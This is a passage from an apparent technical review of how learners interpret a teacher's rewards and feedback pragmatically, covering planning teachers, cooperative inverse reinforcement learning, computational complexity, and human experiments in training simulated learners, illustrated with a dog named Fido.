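In the model, when there are only two options, the best teaching is to answer 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse one, whatever their exact values. The learner can then identify the better option from a single answer. A simpler action-signalling learner would reach the same conclusion, but a literal bandit learner would have to try both options several times.

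In outline, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The learner draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and chooses the option that would be best under them. This rule is known as *Thompson sampling*, and it makes the learner explore more while it is uncertain.
2. The teacher responds.
3. For the weights it is considering, the learner works out what a literal learner would choose next after each possible response, and so how likely a teacher with those weights was to give the response it received.
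4. It updates its beliefs, using a normal distribution as an approximation because the exact calculation is impractical.

To plan several steps ahead, Peltola and colleagues replace the options the learner might choose next with a single imaginary option. This option's features are the average of the possible options' features, weighted by how likely the learner is to choose each, so the plan doesn't have to follow every option separately.

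Not every teacher plans, so another learner allows for two kinds of teacher. It assumes that each response comes from a planning teacher with some unknown probability, and otherwise from a teacher who just reports the option's reward. It estimates this probability along with the weights.

### How much planning helped in simulations

The main experiment simulates a search for a word. In each of 100 runs, the learner could ask about 100 words, one of which was the target, and a simulated teacher answered yes or no. The computer represented each word by ten numbers, based on the contexts in which it appears in news text. With the settings Peltola and colleagues chose, a truthful teacher said yes to the target about 98% of the time, but to a completely unrelated word only about 2% of the time. A truthful teacher therefore almost always says no early in the search.

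A teacher that planned one choice ahead markedly improved a literal learner's results over 30 questions. A pragmatic learner with the same teacher did markedly better still, finding relevant words sooner and ranking all the words more accurately by the end. Planning two to four choices ahead brought further gains, especially at three and four. But with a teacher that only reported rewards, the pragmatic learner did much worse than a literal learner. A learner that allowed for both kinds of teacher did about as well with each as a learner that correctly assumed which kind it had.

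The results were similar with 500 words and with data about wines and leaves. They were weaker when more of the words were relevant, because a truthful yes was then common enough to guide a learner that takes feedback literally. Planning is therefore most useful when honest feedback is almost always the same. Performance also fell sharply when the simulated teacher often failed to choose the best response.

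In another experiment, the learner had to tell good wines from less good ones and asked about whichever wine it was least sure of. With a teacher planning one step ahead, it needed about 20 answers to nearly match the accuracy of a learner that had the labels of all 2,000 available wines.

These are strong results, but the simulated teachers had the true weights, described the options with the same features as the learner, and had an exact model of how a literal learner would update its beliefs and choose. The pragmatic learner also had the right value of β. Peltola and colleagues ran a small study with ten people as teachers, too, with encouraging results.

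### The cost of a false response

*Teaching to Learn* (2020) objects that manipulating a learner in this way does not prepare it for future tasks. In the kitchen, for example, a literal Fido who receives a false −1 on the rug and a truthful 1 on the porch estimates the weight on warmth at −0.57 and the weight on being out of the way at 0.29. He is in the right place, but he has concluded that his owner dislikes warmth. If she then opens a draughty passage that scores (−1, 0) and is worth nothing to her, Fido moves there because he values it at 0.57 and the porch at 0.29.

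A smaller lie would have avoided this, because any negative response on the rug sends Fido to the porch. After a response of −0.1 followed by a truthful 1, he values the passage at 0.18 and the porch at 0.43. The owner in Peltola and colleagues' model has no reason to choose the smaller lie unless her planning includes the new place. A planner whose goal included the accuracy of Fido's final beliefs would also prefer it.

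*Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (2021) describes the method as a variant of reward shaping, and Peltola and colleagues make the same comparison. But unlike potential-based shaping, planned responses can change which policy is best. They replace the true rewards and are safe only for the choices the teacher has considered.

### Learning from the examples a teacher passes over

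Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, avoid false responses by having the teacher choose among true examples. Their learner has a set of numerical parameters ν and improves them by *gradient descent*. It calculates the gradient of its error on an example, which is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves its parameters a small way in the opposite direction. If g is the gradient and η the learning rate, a literal learner's update is

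new ν = ν − ηg.

In each round the teacher and learner see a random batch of examples. The learner reports its prediction for each one, and the teacher picks the example that she expects to bring it closest to the target parameters ν⋆. She may not know the learner's parameters, or may describe the examples with different features, so she gives each example the score

−η² |g|² + 2η (learner's error − teacher's error).

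The first term penalises examples that would make the learner take too large a step. The second favours examples on which the learner does much worse than the teacher.

The pragmatic learner assumes that the teacher picks an example by softmax, with β multiplying the scores. It then looks for parameters that make the chosen example likely to be true and also likely to have been her choice. This leads to the update

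new ν = ν − ηg − 2βη² (g − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average gradient over the whole batch, weighted by the probability of each example being chosen. The last term moves the learner further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the others. If β is 0, the learner assumes a random choice and the term disappears.

For instance, suppose the learner has to find a single number ν and predicts νx for an input x. The true value of ν is 1, the learner starts at 0, and η is 0.1. The batch contains x = 1 with the answer 1, and x = 0.5 with the answer 0.5. If the error is half the squared difference, the teacher picks the first example, and a literal learner moves to 0.1. Yuan and colleagues' algorithm makes the same move, then computes the extra term at 0.1. With β at 100, the extra term moves the learner to 0.61.

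More trust can slow learning. With β at 1,000 the learner reaches only 0.20, and with β at 2,000 it barely passes 0.10. A learner that is almost certain the teacher would pick the first example learns nothing extra when she does.

This affects the strength of the paper's main theorem. Yuan and colleagues prove that with a large enough β, a pragmatic learner makes at least as much progress in a round as a literal one. The proof requires the chosen example to have the highest score by the learner's own estimate and to be more useful than the runner-up. But as β grows, the extra term shrinks towards zero, so the guaranteed advantage can be tiny. In their experiments, they used the largest β that still left the learner uncertain of the teacher's choice.

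A second result is that, over the whole course of teaching, the pragmatic learner converges no more slowly than the literal one, up to a small error. This holds if the batches are varied enough and a learner that is ahead of another stays ahead after each receives its best example. Other researchers had already shown that the second condition holds when error is measured as squared difference.

The simulations covered regression, image classification, simplifying equations and inferring rewards from demonstrated moves on a grid, with batches of 20 examples. A helpful teacher improved a literal learner's results only modestly, whereas the pragmatic learner converged within 2,000 steps and did far better on most tasks. The pragmatic learner kept much of this advantage when it could compare the chosen example with only one of the others. It could also learn from an adversarial teacher who always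 picked the least useful example, provided it knew the teacher was doing this and used a negative β.

Part of the gain may come from taking larger steps. All the learners had a learning rate of 0.001, but with β around 10,000, the multiplier on the extra term was about 0.02, or 20 times the learning rate. A comparison with literal learners that also took larger steps would show how much of the benefit comes from reasoning about the teacher. The advantage did depend on the teacher choosing the examples, since it disappeared when they were random.

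Although teaching takes many rounds here, the teacher never plans beyond the current one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such greedy teaching is not optimal, even for a teacher who knows everything about the learner. It does less harm in their setting than in Fido's, because each new batch is random and the teacher's current choice doesn't affect which examples she can choose from later. To use the method for evaluative feedback, one could replace the batch with the responses available to the owner after a given step. Fido would then compare the biscuit he got with the silence or scolding he might have got, but the owner would still not consider how her response affects his next step.

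### Teaching as part of a shared task

In both of these models, the teacher only teaches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a more general game in which a human and a robot both act on the world. They receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Neither has a separate goal of teaching or learning, so the human teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot will increase their shared reward.

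The paper's name comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, learning what the person wants does not change the robot's own reward function. For example, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should fetch some for the owner, but should not start trying to get coffee for itself.

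Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this can be a poor way to teach. In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, the two choices give equal totals, because the 92 staples that she and the robot would make together are worth as much as 51 pairs.

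Another test used demonstrations on a grid with rewards scattered across it. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that took the robot's inferences into account visited other good spots too. Across 500 reward functions, the robot behaved better after this second kind of demonstration. It did best when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat unreliable. If it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path, and the demonstrator had no way to show which was right.

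The two players always have a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's beliefs about the reward function. This turns the game into a decision problem for a single planner with incomplete information, which is much easier to solve than a general game between two players with private information. As in Peltola and colleagues' model, the learner's beliefs are part of the planning problem's state.

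The game allows any human action to serve as feedback, including a demonstration, a correction or a press of a button marked "good". If pressing the button has no effect on the task, it is useful only for changing the robot's beliefs. But if the players can agree on everything before the human learns the reward function, their best pair of policies may not use the button as praise. Fido and his owner could number his 2,592 possible policies and use biscuits and scoldings as the ones and zeros of a code. Twelve responses would then identify any policy, whatever Fido was doing at the time, compared with up to fourteen truthful answers of "correct" or "wrong". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that such coordination is infeasible in reality.

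### A human who notices what the robot is doing

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfectly rational human with one who chooses by softmax, and they let her see the robot's action before she chooses her own. This is also the order of events in evaluative feedback. If b stands for the robot's beliefs, their human chooses an action with probability

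π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

and the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, with these probabilities as its feedback model. Q includes the rewards that the two can expect later, which depend on what the robot will believe. So Q depends on how the robot updates its beliefs, and the update depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of the task. At each point they look for human choices and robot interpretations that fit each other, as in Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching with examples. The difference is that the teacher in that model wants the learner to have the right belief, whereas this human wants dinner.

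In the test case, a human and a robot make dinner, and the human doesn't tell the robot which meal she wants. In one example she wants soup, but the robot's best guess is salad. On her second turn she waits. A human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A literal robot learns too little from the wait, and the meal fails. Waiting works as feedback here because she could have done something useful instead.

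With four possible recipes, the success rates were as follows.

| How reliably the human chooses the better action | Human teaches and robot is pragmatic | Human acts as if alone and robot is literal |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 29% | 24% |
| β = 2.5 | 70% | 38% |
| β = 5 | 97% | 46% |
| Always | 100% | 71% |

The two columns differ in both the human's behaviour and the robot's, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. Also, the humans were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot expected. Fisac and colleagues add that there may be several solutions, as in Shafto and colleagues' model.

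In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to solve such games with less computation and applied it to larger ones. Their simulated humans also chose actions that were worse for the immediate task but were better signals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if one exchange can settle everything the robot is unsure about, planning one round ahead is enough to solve the whole game exactly.

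### Finding out what the learner believes

Planning also requires the teacher to know what the learner currently believes. The teacher in Peltola and colleagues' model can calculate this from the history of the interaction. In Yuan and colleagues' model, the learner reports its predictions, whereas Fido's owner has to judge from the dog's behavior.

Research on teaching by demonstration shows how much this knowledge helps. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher who picks each demonstration to bring the learner's parameters as close as possible to the target. If she knows the learner's parameters and update rule, and has a rich enough choice of demonstrations, the number she needs grows only logarithmically with the accuracy she wants. In a driving simulator, a teacher who didn't know the update rule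 did nearly as well, but she could watch the learner drive many times from every starting point.

Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allow only one drive per round, which is closer to an owner watching her dog. Their teacher infers the learner's policy from that drive and can start the next one where she is least sure of the policy. An owner could do the same by putting Fido down in a part of the yard where she doesn't know what he will do. This would also let her comment on steps he would not otherwise have tried.

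Alternatively, the learner can volunteer the information. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a robot that infers what its teacher thinks it believes, then chooses a statement to correct her. Earlier work with human participants found that well-chosen statements led people to teach more informatively.

Recent systems for training language models as tutors measure the effects of feedback instead of deriving them from a model of the learner. *AdaTutor* (2026) generates feedback in several teaching styles at the same point in a dialogue, then has the student attempt the problem after each. The tutor learns to prefer the style that most often leads to a correct answer, which amounts to planning one step ahead. *Sherpa* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the tutor on how much the student improves over a whole dialogue, so it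 can credit an explanation for progress that comes several turns later. Both methods fit the tutor to the students it practised on, and neither requires the student to reason about why the tutor chose its feedback.

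## How much computation do these learners need?

A learner that infers why its teacher chose a response needs more computation than one that takes feedback at face value. Some of the learners described so far could run on a pocket calculator, while others would take minutes on a fast computer to process a single reward.

To compare the learners, we need a single task. We use Fido's yard again, but now he can try all four moves on every tile, and a step into the fence leaves him where he was. The target policy also covers the house tile, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 policies instead of 2,592. His owner has five possible responses, from a shock to a biscuit, the same ones Ho and colleagues gave as buttons to participants who trained learning algorithms. A training day lasts at most ten steps, as it did in those experiments.

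In the formulas below, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions in each state, F is the number of possible responses, and H is the number of hypotheses about what the owner wants. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying a probability by a likelihood.

### From running totals to planning teachers

Some of the reward maximisers in Ho and colleagues' experiments used *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method. The learner keeps a value estimate for each of the S × A = 36 pairs of state and action. After each response, it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards the feedback plus the discounted value of the best next action. It also keeps 36 *eligibility traces*, which record how recently it took each action in each state, so that a biscuit at the door can raise the estimates for the steps that led there. In total, it stores 72 numbers and changes at most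 36 estimates per response.

Other reward maximisers in the same experiments had a map of the yard and used it to plan. They kept 36 reward estimates and recalculated every value after each response by *value iteration*, which applies the equation for Q to all 36 pairs repeatedly until the values converge. With γ at 0.9, each sweep through the pairs removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so 44 sweeps bring it below 1% of its starting size, which takes 44 × 36 = 1,584 updates per response.

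An action-signalling learner with an arbitrary prior over policies has to store 262,144 probabilities and multiply every one of them after each response. This takes about two megabytes and is easy for a computer. But the number of probabilities is A^S, so on a 15-by-15 grid it would have 136 digits.

If the prior treats the tiles as independent, almost all of this computation is unnecessary. The posterior splits into nine separate ones, and Fido needs only his 36 running totals, one for each action on each tile. Each response adds one number to one total. Although Fido treats feedback as communication, he now needs less computation than either reward maximiser, because he never has to work out what a step leads to.

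The learner needs more computation to generalise from one tile to another. If every tile is worth −1, 0 or +1 to the owner, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 reward functions. That is fewer than the number of policies, but the learner has to solve a planning problem for each reward function to find the best behaviour under it. At 1,584 updates per problem, this takes about 31 million updates before training starts. Processing each response then takes 19,683 multiplications. The posterior no longer splits by tile, because the reward on one tile can change the best action on all the others.

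Merging reward functions that recommend the same behaviour saves a good deal of computation, and left Ho and colleagues with only 398 policies in their yard. A finer scale of rewards requires more computation, since five levels per tile would give nearly two million reward functions.

A pragmatic learner also has to consider the responses it did not get. For one step, it needs a table with a row for each of the F responses and a column for each of the H reward functions, or F × H = 98,415 entries. Computing the literal learner's conclusions takes one pass over the table. Each level of recursion adds two more passes, one for the teacher's choices and one for the learner's new conclusions. A learner of depth n therefore needs (2n + 1) × F × H operations, which is about 295,000 at depth 1 and 492,000 at depth 2.

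These figures assume that the program saves each layer before it computes the next. Ouyang and Frank describe a simpler arrangement, in which the pragmatic learner repeatedly calls the teacher model, which repeatedly calls the literal learner. If every call starts from scratch, each level multiplies the work by F × H instead of adding to it. Depth 1 then takes about 1.9 billion operations and depth 2 about 190 trillion, and the answers are the same.

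If the prior is independent across tiles, interpreting a single response takes little computation, even at great depth. The probabilities for the other eight tiles cancel, which leaves a table of five responses by four possible correct actions.

Fido needs a lot of computation when the teacher chooses a whole day's feedback together. Five responses over ten steps give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences, and to judge how likely a teacher was to choose the one he received, Fido has to normalise over all of them. With 19,683 reward functions, the full table has about 192 billion entries and takes up 1.5 terabytes. Recomputing entries as he needs them saves memory but takes more time. Independence between tiles doesn't reduce the computation here either. It would let him solve one small problem per tile if his route were fixed, but a scolding sends him to different tiles than a biscuit does.

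A learner facing a planning teacher has a similar problem. If Fido chooses his steps predictably, each history branches five ways per step, so a ten-step plan has 5 + 25 + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030 histories. He has to value each one under every reward function the teacher might have, which makes about 240 billion values. If he sometimes picks any of the four moves at random, each history branches twenty ways per step, and a ten-step plan has more than ten trillion complete histories. If he chooses predictably and plans only four responses ahead, he has 780 histories to consider and about 15 million values to compute.

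| Learner | Numbers stored | Operations per response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, trial and error | 2SA = 72 | up to SA = 36 |
| Reward maximiser that plans with a map | 2SA = 72 | 44SA = 1,584 |
| Literal learner, any prior over policies | A^S = 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Literal learner, tiles independent | SA = 36 | 1 |
| Literal learner over reward functions | H(S + 1) = 196,830 | H = 19,683, after 31 million in advance |
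| Pragmatic learner of depth n, one response | FH = 98,415, plus the plans | (2n + 1) × 98,415 |
| Pragmatic learner of depth n, ten responses together | F¹⁰H ≈ 192 billion | (2n + 1) × 192 billion, once a day |
| Learner facing a teacher who plans ten steps | a few hundred thousand, one branch at a time | at least 240 billion for the first response |

The calculation in the last row takes about four minutes at a billion operations a second. The size of the hypothesis set and the length of the feedback sequence account for nearly all of the computation, and recursion depth has little effect.

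### The fewest possible lessons

Extra computation cannot make up for missing evidence. Suppose Fido must single out one of 262,144 policies, and the owner has three possible responses and never makes a mistake. Eleven responses can form only 3¹¹ = 177,147 different sequences, so at least two policies must share a sequence, and Fido cannot tell them apart. Twelve responses can form 531,441 sequences, which is more than the number of policies. Fido therefore needs at least 12 rounds in the worst case, however deeply teacher and learner reason about each other. In general, with F possible responses and H policies, the minimum is the smallest t for which Fᵗ is at least H.

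Ordinary feedback doesn't get close to this minimum. An owner who truthfully answers "right" or "wrong" may need to give three answers on each tile, or 27 in all, whereas 18 two-way answers could in principle distinguish all the policies. Reaching 18 would require a prearranged code of ones and zeros.

A learner with a better prior, such as a short list of plausible targets, needs less computation and can learn from fewer rounds of feedback. With three possible responses per round, it takes at least nine rounds to identify one of 19,683 reward functions and at least six to identify one of 398 policies.

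### What complexity theory has proved

The counts above are for particular methods, and a better method might need less computation. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory they require grows with the length of their descriptions, even for the best possible method. Problems in the class P have algorithms whose running time is a polynomial in the length of the description, such as its square or cube. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

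Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compare three planning problems. Each is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps. They assume that there are fewer steps than states and that each probability and reward can be written in a constant number of bits.

- For an ordinary Markov decision process, where the agent sees the state, the problem is P-complete. It has a polynomial-time algorithm and is among the hardest problems that do.
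- For a *partially observable* process (POMDP), where one agent has to act on incomplete information, it is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial amount of memory is enough, but the exact algorithms take exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues credit this result and the one for ordinary processes to a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis.
- For a *decentralised* process (Dec-POMDP), where two or more agents share a goal but see different things, it is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, or NEXP. Here there is a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

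If the task has no final step, the decentralised problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case exactly. But *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that comes within any chosen margin of the best solution in finite time.

The decentralised result is mostly not bad news for a teacher and a learner, even though they are two agents with different information, because the difficulty in the proof comes from neither agent knowing what the other has observed. Bernstein and colleagues encode a puzzle about covering a huge board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment shows each agent one position on the board, and each has to name a tile for its position without knowing which position the other saw. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have settled on the same valid covering in advance.

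Fido's owner has no such problem, because she watches everything he does and he receives every response she gives. The target is the only thing she knows that he doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this feature to turn their cooperative game into a problem for a single agent. They imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see, tells the robot what to do, and gives the human a rule for what to do under each reward function she might have. The result is a POMDP in which each hidden state pairs a world state with a reward function, so Fido's yard has 9 × 19,683 = 177,147 hidden states.

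Other kinds of structure help less. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers decentralised processes in which the agents can jointly work out the state. It reports that solving one is NP-complete, rather than NEXP-complete, if neither agent affects what the other observes or how the other's part of the world changes. Feedback by definition breaks that condition, since Fido observes the owner's response. Giving the agents a goal to reach, such as a house, leaves the problem NEXP-complete.

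### A faster way to solve the cooperative game

The number of actions in the coordinator's problem grows exponentially with the number of reward functions. Each action combines a robot action with a rule that gives the human's action for every reward function. With A_H human actions and H reward functions, there are A_H^H such rules. If the owner has five responses, the robot has four actions and there are two reward functions, the coordinator has 5² × 4 = 100 actions. With 19,683 reward functions, the number of actions has more than 13,000 digits.

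Malik and colleagues found that the planner does not have to compare the rules at all. Planning works backwards from the end of the task, so at each point the planner already knows what the robot would do after each possible human action. For any one reward function, it can therefore calculate which action is best for the human. The value of a robot plan σ in state s, where s includes the reward function, becomes

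α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max Σ P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) α_v(s′),

where the maximum is over human actions a_H, the sum is over next states s′, and v is what the robot's plan prescribes after a_H. Only the robot's actions remain to be searched over, which in Fido's case means four. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that one step of planning takes less time and memory by a factor of order A_H^H. The argument requires a human who knows the state, the reward function and how the robot will react to her. It does not require her to be perfectly rational. If she chooses by softmax, an average over her likely actions replaces the maximum.

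In a kitchen task with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard exact method took 394.5 seconds and the new method took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one solved the task with six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

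This removes one source of exponential growth but leaves another, the number of possible plans. A plan for Fido specifies a step now and a further plan for each of the five responses. There are 4 plans for one step, 4⁶ = 4,096 for two and 4³¹, or about 4.6 quintillion, for three. The algorithm discards most of them as it goes because others do better, but it isn't guaranteed to leave only a few. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that the single-agent problem could still be very challenging. Even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of hidden states takes time exponential in the number of tiles if every combination of tile rewards is possible.

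### Inference without any planning

Working out what the teacher wants can be computationally hard even if neither teacher nor learner plans ahead. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij) considers how hard it is to find the most probable combination of hypotheses, given some observations and a network of dependencies between them. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, for any threshold between 0 and 1. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) adds that calculating the probability of a single hypothesis is also intractable in general, whether exactly or by sampling.

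These results cover arbitrary networks. The calculation becomes tractable if each variable has few values and the network has a small *tree width*, a measure of how far it is from a simple branching tree. Fido's independent tiles are the easiest case, since they have no links. If the nine tiles lay in a row and each depended only on its neighbours, he could pass probabilities along the row with about 8 × 4² = 128 multiplications instead of going through 262,144 policies.

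In the square yard, with links between adjacent tiles, the learner has to consider up to four tiles together. That means an easily manageable 4⁴ = 256 combinations for each tile. On a 15-by-15 grid, the learner would have to consider 16 tiles together, or about 4.3 billion combinations. Local links therefore allow some generalisation with moderate computation in a small yard, but the computation still grows exponentially with the yard's width.

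A worst-case result means that some inputs of each size are hard, but a typical lesson may not be among them. In most lessons the owner has a simple goal, Fido visits a few tiles, and a handful of responses rules out nearly every alternative, so Fido can drop those from his calculations. A program that runs fast on such lessons doesn't refute the theorem. Kwisthout and colleagues point out that approximate algorithms can run quickly and perform well on some inputs while the general problem remains intractable, and they want modellers to specify those inputs.

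### Ways to make the calculation smaller

The most direct remedy is to consider only a few hypotheses. Ouyang and Frank gave their learners only three rules because they could not search every possible rule. For the same reason, they limited the teacher's alternatives to sets of examples that people had written. Fido's owner could likewise be modelled as choosing among a few hundred typical training days instead of 9.8 million sequences. However, the learner cannot recognise a target that is missing from its list of hypotheses, and it misjudges how informative a response is if the list of alternatives is unrepresentative.

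A learner that samples keeps the full set of hypotheses but considers only some of them. Suppose Fido draws 1,000 policies at random and keeps those that fit what he knows. Each time he learns the right action for a tile, he eliminates about three quarters of the remaining policies, so after five tiles he has about one left. He can do better by making new candidates from the remaining policies, changing the action on one tile at a time, but he may then get stuck among similar policies.

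Planners can also sample possible futures instead of examining all of them. When Malik and colleagues added their faster update to such a planner, it averaged 0.63 out of 1 with four recipes and four ingredients, compared with 0.43 for the standard version with the same number of samples. Results varied widely from run to run. Sampling is harder for a teacher who is unsure what the learner believes, because she needs beliefs about its beliefs. Yuan and colleagues note that such approximations have been used only with literal learners and on fairly simple tasks.

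Many models also limit the recursion depth. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* limits both the listener's recursion depth and its number of samples, and uses less depth for claims that mention few beliefs about other beliefs. But if a program stores each layer, stopping at depth 1 instead of depth 2 avoids only two passes over the table. Limiting depth reduces the computation much more when each level contains a plan, and it helps more when the learner has to hold the intermediate results in working memory.

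Gradient updates don't require a list of hypotheses. Yuan and colleagues point out that methods that repeatedly rescale a table work only for a finite, usually small, set of hypotheses, whereas their learner can adjust continuous parameters. For Fido, nine adjustable rewards could replace 19,683 reward functions. The literal version calculates one gradient per round, and the pragmatic version calculates one for every example in the batch, or 20 in their simulations. The learner keeps only a single best guess, so it has no record of whether the evidence also supports a very different one. It may also stay at a poor guess if small adjustments don't lead to a better one.

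A more ambitious approach is to solve many small teaching problems exactly, using the full recursive calculation, and then train a neural network to go straight from a lesson to the pragmatic learner's conclusion. The trained network takes the same time to answer whether the original recursion had a depth of 1 or 10. Ouyang and Frank suggested in 2017 that neural versions of pedagogical learning might be more efficient, but they did not build one.

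Whether the network saves computation depends on how often it is used. If solving one training problem takes as much computation as answering one of Fido's questions exactly, a network trained on 100,000 problems saves computation only after about 100,000 responses. That is far too many for one dog, but reasonable for a system that serves millions of people. The network also builds in the modeller's assumptions about the teacher, and changing them may require solving a new set of problems and retraining it. If the exact problem is NP-hard, a network of moderate size almost certainly gives wrong answers in some cases, and its output may not show which.

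The language-model tutors AdaTutor and Sherpa, both from 2026, don't need to compute the recursion because they learn from students' results rather than by imitating a recursive answer. But modellers then have no exact solution to check the tutors against.

### What hardness implies for a theory of minds

A child interprets a scolding in a second or two, so a theory of how she does it can't be right if it requires a calculation that no physical device could finish in that time. This applies even to computational-level theories, which leave the mental steps open, because NP-hardness is a property of the problem and not of any particular method. If a theory says the child reaches the right answer for every possible lesson, and finding those answers is intractable, then she has no fast way of reaching them.

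Many modellers reply that the mind only approximates the ideal answer. Kwisthout and colleagues object that this only helps if the approximation is itself tractable, which it isn't in general. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, considers three things it could mean for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each. If a child uses a simple rule that happens to agree with the ideal learner most of the time, it isn't obvious that the ideal learner explains what she is doing.

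A more promising answer is to narrow the theory's scope. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues treat tractability as a constraint on rational explanations of behaviour, and describe how such explanations could meet it while still claiming that people act "as if" they were solving a rational problem. For feedback, a theorist might propose that people consider only a few possible targets, or that they expect teachers to plan no more than a step or two ahead. Either proposal would make the calculation manageable, but it could turn out to be false. If learners consider only a few targets, for example, they should have unusual trouble with a target that is simple to describe but unlike anything they expected.

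*Intentional communication* argues that the computational complexity of communication depends on the situation. Interpreting a biscuit is easy when the owner and the dog already know what biscuits mean. It is harder when a listener has to work out what a speaker means by a word during the conversation, much as a dog has to when its owner has just started using a whistle. Van de Braak, de Haan and colleagues (2022) study this harder case in *Intractability of Bayesian belief-updating during communication* and prove that leading models of communication are intractable.

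A normative model can still serve as a standard of comparison. A computer can solve the nine-tile yard exactly, and a researcher can then measure how far a person falls short of that solution. Hardness is a bigger problem for advice, where a simpler rule that a parent can follow may be the better recommendation even though it does worse in theory.

People may also avoid much of the calculation by asking. *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) compared pragmatic reasoning with a simpler strategy, in which a confused listener signals the problem and the speaker helps to resolve it, and found that the simpler strategy can reduce the computational burden. Fido could do something similar by hesitating with one paw over the tulips and looking back at his owner. This takes a moment and requires another response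 from her, but he no longer has to work out everything she might have meant by the last one.

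## Do people teach in the way these models assume?

In 2019, Ho and colleagues tested which kinds of learner people can train with rewards and punishments. They ran three experiments in the nine-tile yard, each with 180 people recruited online. Each participant trained one learner over ten game days and responded to each of its steps with a shock, a scolding, nothing, praise or a biscuit. The researchers promised participants a bonus that depended on how well the learner did on its own afterwards.

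There were six types of learner. Two were action-signalling learners, one with a uniform prior over policies and one with the prior that left only 398 policies. The other four were reward maximisers. Two learned by trial and error and two planned with a map, and in each pair one started out neutral and the other optimistic. An optimistic learner assumes that untried actions bring high rewards, so it tries them before settling on a choice. A neutral learner tends to stick with the first action that earned it a reward.

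In Experiment 3a, the dog followed its current policy on 80% of steps and acted randomly on the rest. In Experiment 3b, it never acted randomly. Experiment 3c repeated 3a with a four-year-old boy named Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without treading mud into a white carpet. The responses for him ranged from harsh scolding to high praise.

Ho and colleagues first used simulated teachers to check that ten days were enough to train the learners. Teachers that gave a high reward for entering the house and a moderate punishment for entering the garden or walking backwards succeeded with all six learners. Teachers that rewarded every correct step and punished every wrong one succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners. So a person who treated feedback as an incentive could have trained any of the six.

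### Which learners people could train

Participants taught all six types of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners consistently went into the house. The reward maximisers tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise and biscuits.

Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the learner finished in fewer than seven steps, and used logistic models to compare the learners. A positive number in the table means that the learner named first had higher odds of success. Standard errors are in brackets.

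| Comparison | 3a: dog, some random steps | 3b: dog, no random steps | 3c: child, some random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-signalling over reward-maximising | 0.35 (0.093) | 1.71 (0.39) | 0.40 (0.089) |
| Change in that advantage per day | 0.07 (0.018) | 1.03 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.022) |
| Planning with a map over trial and error | −0.48 (0.18) | −5.21 (1.11) | −0.79 (0.18) |
| Neutral over optimistic | 0.44 (0.18) | 2.00 (0.99) | −0.36 (0.18) |

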